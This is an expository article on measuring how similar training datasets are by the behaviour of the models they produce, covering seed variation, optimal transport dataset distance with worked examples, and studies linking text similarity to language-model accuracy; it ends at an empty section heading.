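# Measuring the similarity of training datasets by the models they produce

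## What it means for two datasets to imply the same model

Dataset similarity is a number that measures how alike two collections of data are. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers compute it to judge whether a predictive model will still work on new data, to choose a large dataset for training a model before training it further on a scarce one, or to check simulated data against real data. Similar datasets do not necessarily produce similar models, however. Models trained on two datasets that share nearly every example can behave differently, and it is possible to get exactly the same model from datasets with no examples in common.

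A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. Training searches for weights that make the outputs fit the examples in a dataset. The loss is a number that measures how badly they fit, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A typical run starts from random weights, then repeats the same steps thousands of times. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an image or a whole dataset, so that one can compute distances between such items.

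### From a dataset to a distribution over models

The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a model: the architecture (the layout of the network), the starting weights, the optimiser (the rule for taking steps), the settings and the random seed. *ModelDiff* (2022) describes it as a map from training datasets to models. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Because the choice of seed is arbitrary, it makes sense to let it vary and treat the resulting model as random. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) does this for a single input, treating the outcome of training on a set and evaluating the model on that input as a random variable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the whole model, treating each training run as one sample from a probability distribution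 over models that is determined by the dataset.

This gives "the same model" a strict meaning. Two datasets imply the same model, for a given learning algorithm, if they lead to the same distribution of outputs on every input. Real datasets will almost never manage that exactly, so one needs a distance. Fix a set T of test inputs and a way d of scoring the difference between two outputs. The behaviour distance between datasets A and B is then

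B(A, B) = the average of d(output of a model trained on A, output of a model trained on B), over all inputs in T and over many pairs of seeds.

Seed variation is the same quantity with A on both sides, B(A, A), where the two models differ only in their seeds.

The definition compares outputs and ignores weights because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. This can happen, for example, when they have the same internal units in a different order. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, followed the Pythia family of language models through late training. The weights kept changing, roughly as in Brownian motion, while the probabilities that the models gave to texts hardly changed.

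### A line through the origin

The simplest useful example is a straight line through the origin, y = bx. Least squares finds the slope b that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − bx)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σx(y − bx) = 0, so b = Σxy / Σx².

| Dataset | Σxy | Σx² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(1, 2), (2, 4)} | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| {(10, 20)} | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| {(1, 2), (2, −4)} | −6 | 5 | −1.2 |
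| {(1, 0), (2, 5)} | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The sets {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(10, 20)} have no points in common and differ in size, but they give the same least-squares line through the origin. Changing one label in the first set from 4 to −4 lowers the slope from 2 to −1.2.

Least squares depends on the data only through the two sums, so any datasets that share them are equivalent for it. The set {(1, 0), (2, 5)} shares both with {(1, 2), (2, 4)}, even though neither of its points lies on the fitted line. The set {(10, 20)} also gives a slope of 2, but only the ratio of its sums matches. Datasets that produce the same model on their own may produce different models once the same data are added to each. For example, adding the point (1, −4) moves the two sets with sums 10 and 5 to a slope of 1, but moves {(10, 20)} only to about 1.94.

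Whether two datasets imply the same model depends on the learning algorithm. A least-squares fit of y = bx gives y = 2x for both {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(1, 0), (2, 5)}. If the line may also have an intercept, y = a + bx, the first dataset still gives y = 2x, but the second gives y = 5x − 5. So no number computed from two datasets alone can be the right measure of their similarity for every learning algorithm.

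The choice of test inputs matters just as much. Lines with slopes 2 and −1.2 differ by 3.2 times the size of x, so they are 4.8 apart on average at inputs 1 and 2, 320 apart at 100, and equal at 0. The same problem is less obvious with language models. A test set of only programming tasks would miss emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data such as insecure code.

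We also have to choose how to score the differences between models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each language model by the log-probabilities it gives to a fixed list of texts. Distances between these vectors estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) applies the method to answers given to prompts, and also measures distance in meaning. It generates ten answers per prompt from each model, embeds them, and takes one minus their average similarity. Two models that give the same advice in different words can be far apart by KL divergence but close in meaning, so the choice of measure depends on what the comparison is for.

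### How much the seed changes by itself

Least squares gives the same slope every time it is fitted to the same data, but a neural network also depends on the random seed used in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two general-purpose instruction datasets, five times for each combination, changing only the seed. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights fulfilled 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers rather than in training. But a researcher who had trained one model on each of two datasets and seen the same gap could easily have attributed it to the data.

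Some effects of the datasets were still visible despite the variation between seeds. Fine-tuning on either dataset raised the harmfulness of both models in every case. Changing the answers in the data also had an effect worth measuring. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had generated itself, the scores, again averaged over five seeds, were much lower.

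*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the problem to using a ruler, where one should measure the same object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Rerunning an unchanged recipe with new seeds produced roughly twice as much variation, but the error bars in papers usually cover only the sampling error. Few people repeat runs, probably because of the cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models, and it uses only three seeds itself.

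Kishino and colleagues provide a common scale for comparing language models trained from scratch. On 10,000 fixed texts, the median KL divergence was 0.12 bits per byte between copies of one Pythia model that differed only in seed, 0.48 between Pythia models of different sizes, and 0.40 between assorted base models and their fine-tuned versions. So fine-tuning typically moves a model about three times as far as changing the seed does. This comparison is loose because the seed figure comes from a single model size and excludes two of the nine available seeds, which had spikes in their training loss. The values also depend on the texts. Other random samples from the same corpus gave consistent results, but nobody checked other kinds of text.

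Seed variation also depends on the stage of training, the size of the model and the words being predicted. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the KL divergence between seeds over the course of training. The runs converged sharply, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except that the smaller models did not converge again. Seeds agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. A dataset effect must therefore be larger to stand out from seed variation on a test set full of unusual vocabulary.

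Averages can also hide an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Comparing averages alone would make that example look unimportant. They suggest also comparing the variances, or comparing the full output distributions by optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. With only a handful of runs per dataset, though, the difference between averages is often all one can estimate.

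### Three things a measure might predict

Researchers who propose a dataset measure usually show that it predicts something. What it predicts varies, and the differences are easy to lose.

Transferability is how much training first on one dataset helps or harms later performance on another. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a trained model gets right. The behaviour distance measures similarity of behaviour, which is whether models trained separately on the two datasets give the same outputs.

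Two models can have the same accuracy but give different answers. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may fail on the same 20 questions or on entirely different ones, so they may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 questions. A measure of dataset similarity could therefore predict both scores perfectly without predicting whether the models fail on the same questions. However, agreement between models limits how much their accuracy can differ. If two models give different answers to only two of the 100 questions, their scores can differ by at most two points, though this limit applies only to those 100 questions.

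Transferability differs even more from similarity of behaviour. If every label in a copy of a set of cat and dog photographs is swapped, a network trained on the copy still has to learn to tell cats from dogs as well as one trained on the original. A little fine-tuning should correct its labels, so transfer between the two sets should be excellent. Before that fine-tuning, however, the two networks disagree about nearly every picture. Transfer also depends on direction, since a huge general collection of text may help with a small legal one far more than the reverse, whereas the behaviour distance is the same in both directions for any symmetric score d. A strong correlation between a similarity measure and transferability is a real result, but it doesn't establish that the measure also predicts similarity of behaviour.

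### What existing measures were built to detect

In *Methods for quantifying dataset similarity*, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2024) reviewed 118 measures, sorted them into ten classes and rated them on 22 criteria. They included only methods that handle several variables at once, compare whole datasets or distributions, and make no specific assumption such as normality. Most of these methods treat a dataset as a sample from an underlying distribution and compare the distributions. Many were originally statistics for two-sample tests, which check whether two samples come from the same source. Most cannot sensibly handle a target variable, the label that a model is supposed to predict.

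The energy statistic, which ranked second on the criteria, is typical. It is twice the average distance between points from different datasets, minus the average distance within each dataset (counting each point's zero distance to itself). If both datasets come from one distribution, the result should be small. With the examples in the table as points in a plane, and leaving out a factor for sample size, the statistic is about 36.9 between {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(10, 20)}, which give the same line. It is 4 between {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(1, 2), (2, −4)}, whose lines slope in opposite directions. These results are correct, since the points of the first pair do lie further apart and the statistic doesn't take lines into account.

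A few measures in the survey take the learner into account. Stolte and colleagues explain that Leite, Brazdil and Vanschoren count two datasets as similar when the same learning algorithms perform best on both. But the same algorithm can perform best on two datasets and still produce models that give opposite answers.

The survey's criteria did not cover how well the methods work in practice. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) tested this for 36 of the most promising methods, using artificial data, in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*. They first drew pairs of datasets from a single distribution to measure how high each method's score gets by chance. Then they drew pairs from distributions that differed in mean, spread, correlation or shape, and counted how often the score passed the level that same-distribution pairs exceed only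 5% of the time. They repeated each scenario 500 times. A test by Baringhaus and Franz, which also works with distances between points, did best overall and was close to the best in almost 70% of the scenarios. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Categorical Datasets* (2026) has the same aim for categorical data. Neither study was designed to test whether the scores predict how trained models behave.

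In one group of scenarios, Stolte and colleagues kept the inputs the same and changed only the rule that generates the labels, by flipping the signs of its coefficients, halving them, or replacing them. None of the methods that can use labels did well, and flipped signs and halved coefficients were especially hard to detect. Stolte and colleagues recommend disregarding the labels for now and using the best of the methods that ignore them, though they also call for better methods. That is reasonable advice for detecting differences in general, but it would work very badly for predicting what a model will learn. For example, {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(1, 2), (2, −4)} have the same x values, so the distance between them is zero without their labels.

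## Optimal transport distance between labelled datasets

A distance between labelled datasets has to compare their labels, which is hard when the datasets have no labels in common. For example, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. We can measure how far apart two pictures are by comparing their pixels, but it is harder to compare the category "shoe" with the category "6", an example from Microsoft's *Measuring dataset similarity using optimal transport*. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which needs no training and works for any two classification datasets whose inputs can be compared.

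### Moving one collection of points onto another

Optimal transport began in eighteenth-century France with Gaspard Monge, who wanted to move soil from one place to another while minimizing the sum of each shovelful's mass times the distance it travels. To compare datasets, we replace the soil with probability. Each of the n examples in a dataset carries 1/n of the total mass, and we look for the way to turn one dataset into the other that minimizes the same sum.

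A coupling is a table that records one such plan. Its entry π_ij is the amount of mass that goes from example i of the first dataset to example j of the second. Every row must add up to the mass that example i starts with, and every column to the mass that example j should end up with. An example can split its mass among several destinations, so the two datasets may differ in size. If moving mass costs the squared distance, the least total cost is

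W₂² = the minimum, over all couplings π, of Σ π_ij ‖x_i − x′_j‖².

Its square root, W₂, is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

Suppose we move the points {0, 2} onto {2, 10}. Sending 0 to 2 and 2 to 10 gives a mean squared distance of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. Leaving 2 where it is and sending 0 to 10 gives (0 + 100)/2 = 50. Every other coupling mixes these two plans and gives a value in between, so W₂² is 34. The plans differ because squaring gives long moves more weight. Without squaring, the mean distance would be 5 for both.

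### From labels to distributions

OTDD uses optimal transport twice, first to compare labels. It represents each label by the distribution of inputs that carry it, so "6" becomes the collection of all pictures labelled 6. The distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance between their collections. This works even for "shoe" and "6", since both are represented by pictures.

Next, the cost of matching one labelled example with another adds the squared distance between the inputs to the squared distance between the labels. Finally, one minimises the total cost over all couplings of the two datasets. In the squared form that *Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) also uses, the result is

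OTDD² = the minimum, over all couplings π, of Σ π_ij [ ‖x_i − x′_j‖² + W₂²(α_i, α′_j) ],

where α_i is the distribution of all inputs in the first dataset that share example i's label, and α′_j is the same for example j of the second.

A simpler method would represent each label by the average of its inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi considered this too crude for real data. The collections {0, 12} and {2, 10}, for example, both average 6.

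They did adopt a less drastic shortcut, which is to treat each label's inputs as a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance between two Gaussians has an exact formula,

W₂² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½),

so there is no inner transport problem left to solve. For inputs on a line it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The collections {0, 2} and {2, 10} have means 1 and 6 and standard deviations 1 and 4, which gives 25 + 9 = 34, the same as before.

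The Gaussian formula is exact there because any pair of points is a shifted and stretched copy of any other pair. When it isn't exact, it underestimates the distance. For example, {−1, 1} and the eight points {−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2} both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives zero, while the true squared distance is 1. But on samples of MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found that the Gaussian version came very close to the exact one, especially for larger samples.

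The shortcut is meant to save computing time. Solving a separate label problem for every pair of examples takes time that grows, in the worst case, as n⁵ log n, so doubling the data multiplies the work by more than 32. The Gaussian version's worst-case time grows as n²d + d³, where d is the number of values that describe an input. Computing each distance between labels once and storing it also helps, since two datasets of ten classes need only 100 of them. For MNIST samples below about 5,000 images, the exact version was faster, because each image has 784 pixels and the d³ term dominates.

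The remaining step is the outer problem, which matches the examples themselves. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves it approximately, but faster, by adding a small penalty that favours spread-out couplings. Memory is still a difficulty, because comparing two datasets of 60,000 examples each involves 3.6 billion pairs. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026), which presents a faster solver for GPUs, reports that the official OTDD code falls back to the CPU above 20,000 points.

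### Zero distance between opposite classifiers

Dataset A has four inputs on a line, at 0, 2, 10 and 12. The first two have the label "a" and the last two have the label "b". The swapped dataset exchanges the two labels. The regrouped dataset gives the outer inputs the label "a" and the inner inputs the label "b". We assume that a classifier trained on each dataset learns all four of its labels correctly.

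| Dataset | Inputs labelled "a" | Inputs labelled "b" | Squared OTDD from A | Inputs on which its classifier agrees with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2 | 10, 12 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped | 10, 12 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Regrouped | 0, 12 | 2, 10 | 42 | 2 of 4 |

For the swapped dataset, we can match every input with itself, so the distance between matched inputs is zero. The input 0 has the label "a" in A and "b" in the swapped dataset, but both labels stand for the same collection, {0, 2}, so the distance between the labels is also zero. The same holds for the other three inputs. The total is zero, even though the two classifiers disagree on every input.

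For the regrouped dataset, matching every input with itself again leaves only the label cost. Both of A's collections, {0, 2} and {10, 12}, are at a squared distance of 50 from {0, 12} and 34 from {2, 10}. Half of the mass must go to each regrouped label, so every coupling has a label cost of (50 + 34)/2 = 42. The dataset at distance zero produces the classifier that disagrees more with A's, so OTDD ranks the two datasets in the wrong order for predicting behaviour.

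This doesn't contradict the proof by Alvarez-Melis and Fusi that OTDD is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only between identical objects. The objects in the proof are distributions over pairs, each made up of an input and the distribution of inputs that share its label. The pairs don't include label names, so A and the swapped dataset count as the same object.

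This method has to ignore label names to compare datasets with disjoint label sets, because a distance between "shoe" and "6" can only come from the pictures. An older method called JDOT, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi discuss, instead penalizes mismatched labels with a classification loss. JDOT would detect the swap, but it requires the datasets to have exactly the same label set, and the researcher has to choose how heavily to penalize a mismatch relative to moving an input. If each mismatch adds a fixed penalty λ, the squared distance between A and the swapped dataset is whatever λ the researcher chose, up to 64, because matching equal names would mean moving some inputs at least 8 units.

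Some uses don't depend on the label names. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found that the coupling between MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, mostly paired each digit with the same digit, without any information about which labels corresponded. Their follow-up, *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2021), used the distance as an objective. They moved the examples of one dataset in small steps that reduced its OTDD to another, and used this to make a fixed model classify a dataset it had not been trained on. Any consistent pairing of new classes with old ones would work for this, as long as one keeps track of it.

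### Does the distance predict transfer?

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested OTDD against transferability, which should be complete for the swapped dataset. They measured transferability as the percentage by which error on a target dataset fell when a model was trained on a source dataset first, compared with training on the target alone.

The first test used MNIST, USPS, Fashion-MNIST, a set of handwritten letters (EMNIST) and a set of Japanese characters (KMNIST). A small image network called LeNet-5 was trained on the source, then its last three layers were fine-tuned on the target with the earlier layers frozen, using ten random seeds for each pair. The rank correlation between distance and improvement was −0.59, so closer sources tended to help more. Although MNIST and USPS both contain digits, MNIST was closer to the letters, which were also the best source for it. Versions of the distance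 that left out the labels, or kept only the average input of each class, gave weaker correlations.

The second test kept the source and target fixed and varied how the source images were transformed. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi cropped, rotated or distorted MNIST before transferring to USPS, making 11 versions including the original. The correlation was −0.85. Cropping improved transfer, and most rotations hurt it. They then varied the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and transferred a larger network to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The correlation was −0.74, but the accuracies ranged only from about 78.5% to a little over 80%. They also discarded pairs whose accuracy varied too much, and it would be useful to know how many, because the effects are so small.

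For text, they used seven datasets of news, encyclopedia entries, reviews and questions. They converted each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers with BERT, an early language model, and computed the distances between the embedded datasets. They then fine-tuned BERT on all the source data, followed by only 100 examples per class of the target. The correlation was again −0.59. Training on another dataset first often made the results much worse, perhaps because it destroyed useful information that BERT already had, so the distance partly predicted which sources would worsen the results most.

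These results are decent for a distance that can be computed without training anything on the datasets (BERT was already trained), but they are weaker than Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's phrase "highly predictive" suggests. A rank correlation of −0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in ranks. The p-value of 0.02 for the digits and letters is also probably too low, because OTDD is the same in both directions and the 16 transfers in the plot therefore have only ten different distances. The 42 text transfers likewise share 21 distances, so OTDD cannot correctly predict both directions of a pair when their results differ.

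A bigger problem for our purposes is that all of these tests fine-tuned the network on the target dataset, which can correct swapped labels, as in the cats and dogs example. OTDD could therefore miss every label swap and still do well in these tests.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi "purposely excluded" the loss function and the class of predictors from their distance. They argued that it was crucial for the distance not to depend on these choices, though they hoped to add such information later. Such a distance is convenient when one has not yet chosen a model, but because it ignores the learner, it cannot be right for every learning algorithm.

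### A faster version by projecting onto a line

Most later work on OTDD has tried to reduce the computation it requires. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, used the fact that transport on a line is easy to compute by sorting both sets of numbers and matching them in order, starting with the smallest in each.

To use this, the method first turns each labelled example into a single number. It projects the inputs onto a random direction and summarises each label by moments of its projected inputs, such as the average of their values or of their squares. It divides each moment by a factorial to keep high powers from growing too large. A random weighted sum then combines the example's own projection with several moments of its label. The method sorts the resulting numbers, computes the transport cost, and averages this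 cost over thousands of random choices.

The time for each projection grows as n log n + dn and doesn't depend on the number of classes. In the paper's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sliced version ran on the full datasets, whereas the other distances ran out of memory above roughly 30,000 examples. The sliced version still doesn't depend on label names, so the distance between A and the swapped dataset remains zero.

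Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the transfer experiments with some changes. For the digits and letters, they measured the gap in accuracy between training on the full target dataset and adapting from a source. The correlation between this gap and distance was about 0.40 for both exact OTDD and the sliced version, and it is positive because a larger gap means worse transfer. For the text datasets, both distances had a Pearson correlation of 0.48 with the gap, and the sliced version took about a tenth of the time. With transformed Tiny-ImageNet as the source, the rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-10 were −0.70 for OTDD and −0.74 for the sliced version.

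When another group ran a similar test, the digits result fell in magnitude from 0.59 to 0.40, while the image-transformation result held up. The setups differ too much for this to count as a strict replication. The pattern makes some sense, since all the sources in the image-transformation experiment are versions of the same pictures and differ in only a few ways.

Other researchers judge new approximations by how closely they follow OTDD. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) reports a different sliced distance that tracks OTDD more closely than the one by Nguyen and colleagues, in a simplified setting that compares datasets only through their class distributions. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) reviews several more. A close approximation is useful for anyone who already wants OTDD, but even a perfect one would reproduce OTDD's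 errors. *RADAR* (2026) lists OTDD and its sliced version as transferability metrics, which fairly describes what the experiments support.

### Adding the decisions that depend on the predictions

In a predict-then-optimise task, a model predicts quantities such as travel costs, and an optimiser uses them to choose an action, such as a route. The predictions matter only because of the action they lead to, so success is measured by regret, which is how much worse that action is than the best one.

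Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), including Alvarez-Melis, give an example in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* where OTDD doesn't help in choosing between two source datasets. Each item has a feature x between −1 and 1 and a utility of 10(x³ − γx), and the task is to pick the most useful item. The target dataset has γ = 0.65, and the source datasets have γ = 0 and γ = 1.2. Both sources are equally far from the target by OTDD, but a linear model trained on the first has zero regret on the target, while one trained on the second has a regret of about 4. This is because the utility is highest at x = 1 for γ = 0 and γ = 0.65, but near x = −0.63 for γ = 1.2.

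Their remedy is to add a third term to the cost of matching two examples:

cost = α_X · (distance between inputs) + α_Y · (distance between labels) + α_W · |g(z; y) − g(z′; y′)|.

Here z is the best decision when the true label is y, and g(z; y) measures how good that decision is. The weights α set the importance of each part. The labels in these tasks are numbers that one can compare directly, so the problem with label names doesn't arise.

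In one test, a network predicted the difficulty of crossing each square of a map from the game Warcraft II, and an optimiser then found the easiest path. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues compared 30 source datasets with one target. The distance with decisions correlated much more strongly with the reduction in regret than the distance without them. However, they chose the weights for both distances to maximise this correlation, so the scores are upper limits on how well the distances would predict that reduction. With preset weights, the distance with decisions also predicted better once the target had about 30 examples. In an inventory task, the decision term added little because the best order quantity followed closely from the label.

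The Warcraft maps were also used to test two goals on the same data. In one, the optimiser minimised only the cost of the path, and in the other, both its cost and its length. The same label changes harmed transfer less under the second goal. A distance based only on inputs and labels is the same for both goals, whereas the decision-aware distance differed in the right direction. But the results depended on the model. Across five networks of increasing size, the distance predicted transfer best for the middle ones and had no consistent relationship with transfer for the largest, whose regret was erratic.

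### A test on wireless data without fine-tuning

In *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how models behave. They divided a simulated university campus into 20 areas and treated each as a dataset that describes how radio signals travel from a base station to points in the area. They trained a model on one area, tested it on the others without fine-tuning, and correlated the drop in performance with the distance between the datasets. Swapping label names would ruin accuracy in such a test, because the model isn't retrained. However, the result is still a score, which doesn't show whether two models make the same mistakes.

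They tested many distances, but not OTDD itself. One was the plain Wasserstein distance, computed separately for each dimension of the data and averaged. When the task was to compress and reconstruct the description of a signal, the Wasserstein distance on the raw data had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss of performance. In two tasks with labels, the correlation was 0.55 for telling whether the direct path to the base station is clear, and only 0.23 for choosing the best of 32 antenna beams.

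Changing the representation of the data made more difference than changing the distance. Morais and colleagues used UMAP, a method that reduces each example to a few numbers while trying to keep similar examples close together. With two numbers per example, the correlation of the Wasserstein distance in the compression task rose from 0.52 to 0.85. The distance between the two datasets' averages, about the simplest measure possible, reached 0.86. An embedding from a compression network trained on all 20 areas raised these correlations to 0.92 and 0.93. But UMAP has to process all of the datasets together, so adding another area can change the distance between two existing ones. Training a compression network on every area also takes much of the work that the distance was supposed to save.

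Morais and colleagues also designed a distance that does use the names of the labels. For each label, it compares the inputs with that label in one dataset to those with the same label in the other, then averages the results. In the example with four inputs, the Wasserstein version of this distance is 10 between A and the swapped dataset and 5 between A and the regrouped one. This order is right because the classifiers disagree on all four inputs in the first case and on two in the second.

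On the campus data, this approach worked best with a version of UMAP that also uses the labels. The correlation reached 0.81 in both labelled tasks, compared with 0.71 and 0.72 for the ordinary Wasserstein distance on the same embedding. On the raw data, the approach was unreliable. Using labels raised the correlation for a simple average distance from 0.07 to 0.75 in the beam task, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18 in the direct-path task. The method also needs the datasets to share most of their labels. It adds a fixed penalty when a label is missing from one of them, and Morais and colleagues concede that these penalties depend too much on the problem.

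## Text similarity and what language models learn

Most text used to train language models has no labels, so OTDD doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers usually compare the texts themselves, by their words or embeddings. Many also assume that a model does best on tasks whose text resembles its pretraining data, the huge collection of text it first learns from. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tests this assumption on a large scale.

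They compared a training dataset with test questions rather than with another training dataset, and measured accuracy rather than behaviour distance. Still, if text similarity reflected what a model learns from the texts, one would expect some sign of it here.

### Words, embeddings and perplexity

The simplest of their measures counts words. It splits each dataset into tokens (words or pieces of words), finds how often each token or pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, and computes the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies,

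KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the frequencies of w in the two datasets. Single tokens carry no information about order, so the divergence between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is zero. Pairs of tokens tell the two sentences apart.

Other measures use embeddings, which should be close together for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test question, Yauney and colleagues computed the highest cosine similarity to any document in the pretraining data and the average over the 1,000 closest documents. For C4, a large collection of web pages, this meant comparing each question with 365 million documents. They also used MAUVE, a score that compares the distributions of embeddings in two whole datasets.

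Perplexity measures how badly a trained model predicts a text. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign that the text resembles the training data, which is useful when they have the model but not the data. Yauney and colleagues computed the perplexity of each question, and of the correct answer given the question.

### The same task in several languages

Yauney and colleagues first kept the task fixed. They took 1,000 posts from two internet forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and had a model identify which forum each post came from. The model was Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. The researchers then translated the posts into other languages.

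The English posts were closest to the Pile in their token frequencies, and the model was most accurate on them. When the researchers translated only part of each post, accuracy tended to fall as the translated part grew. The same pattern appeared in XNLI, a harder task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, the similarity measure only separated English from the other languages and did not usefully rank the others.

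### Different tasks

The next test used multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied selection from a larger benchmark. Besides Pythia, Yauney and colleagues tested T5 v1.1 XL, which was trained only on C4, and Flan-T5 XL, a version further trained on more than 1,800 tasks. They ran the T5 models with and without two worked examples in the prompt. Across six measures and five model settings, they calculated 30 correlations between similarity and accuracy.

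In 30 tests, one or two p-values should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. Yauney and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and required a p-value below 0.0017. None of the correlations met this threshold. The strongest, −0.67 with a p-value of 0.005, was between the divergence of token pairs and Flan-T5's accuracy when given no examples. It was negative, as expected, since a low divergence means similar text, but several others had the wrong sign. For example, Pythia tended to do better on tasks where the correct answers had a higher perplexity.

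With fewer than 20 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to pass this test, so OTDD's −0.59 would have failed too. The results are decent evidence against a strong relationship that holds for every measure and model, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

Some tasks are harder than others, so Yauney and colleagues also compared questions within each task. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. They also found no relationship for a T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, another set of language tasks, whether they compared the questions with the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data.

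The measures gave conflicting results about which tasks resembled the pretraining data. MAUVE and the highest cosine similarity use the same embeddings, and both should rise with similarity, but their correlation across the tasks was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Although neither value is statistically significant, we would expect a clearly positive correlation if both measures captured the same property.

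Yauney and colleagues then asked the model to classify the same forum posts as written before or after noon. The posts were nearly as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance. A measure that uses only the posts can't detect this change. The control shows that similar text is not enough for high accuracy, though similarity may still be useful when a task is feasible.

Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the original assumption. All of the tasks may be so similar to the pretraining data that the remaining differences hardly matter. Similarity might also matter more in models larger than those they tested, which had up to about 7 billion weights. A model that fails at everything can't reveal an effect of similarity, because its accuracy doesn't vary. As a more direct test, they suggest pretraining models on datasets built to be more or less similar to a particular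 task.

### Training data near a test question

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, replied that similarity can explain a significant part of performance if one measures it in the right way. They estimated the density of the training data around each test question,

density(q) = (1/n) Σ K(x_i, q),

where q is the embedding of the question and x_1 to x_n are the embeddings of the training texts. The kernel K is a function that is large when two embeddings are close and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. A high density can therefore come from one very close text or from many moderately close ones.

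In their first experiment, they changed the training data. They took 1,000 test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and made three paraphrases of each. They then added different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies to a dataset for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on these questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and exact copies magnified the increase. The density also predicted accuracy, even though it was calculated without the model's outputs. This is good causal evidence, but leaking test questions into the training data is an extreme form of similarity.

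The results for ordinary pretraining data were less clear. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided the Pile into about 3.5 billion short passages and measured Pythia-6.9B's perplexity on 10,000 of them. Passages with higher density had lower perplexity when density was estimated from the 1,000 nearest passages, but the trend was slightly reversed when it was estimated from a random sample. They suggest that a text that is fairly close to many random texts may be "close to nothing in particular". For MMLU questions, density was not reliably related to the perplexity of the question, and only slightly related to the perplexity of the correct answer.

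The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Near-copies of a test question raise accuracy on it, while ordinary differences in similarity have small effects that depend on how one measures them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also used passages of about 50 words, shorter than the texts Yauney and colleagues compared. The shorter length may have helped, but they tested too few other lengths to know.

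### Choosing training data by similarity

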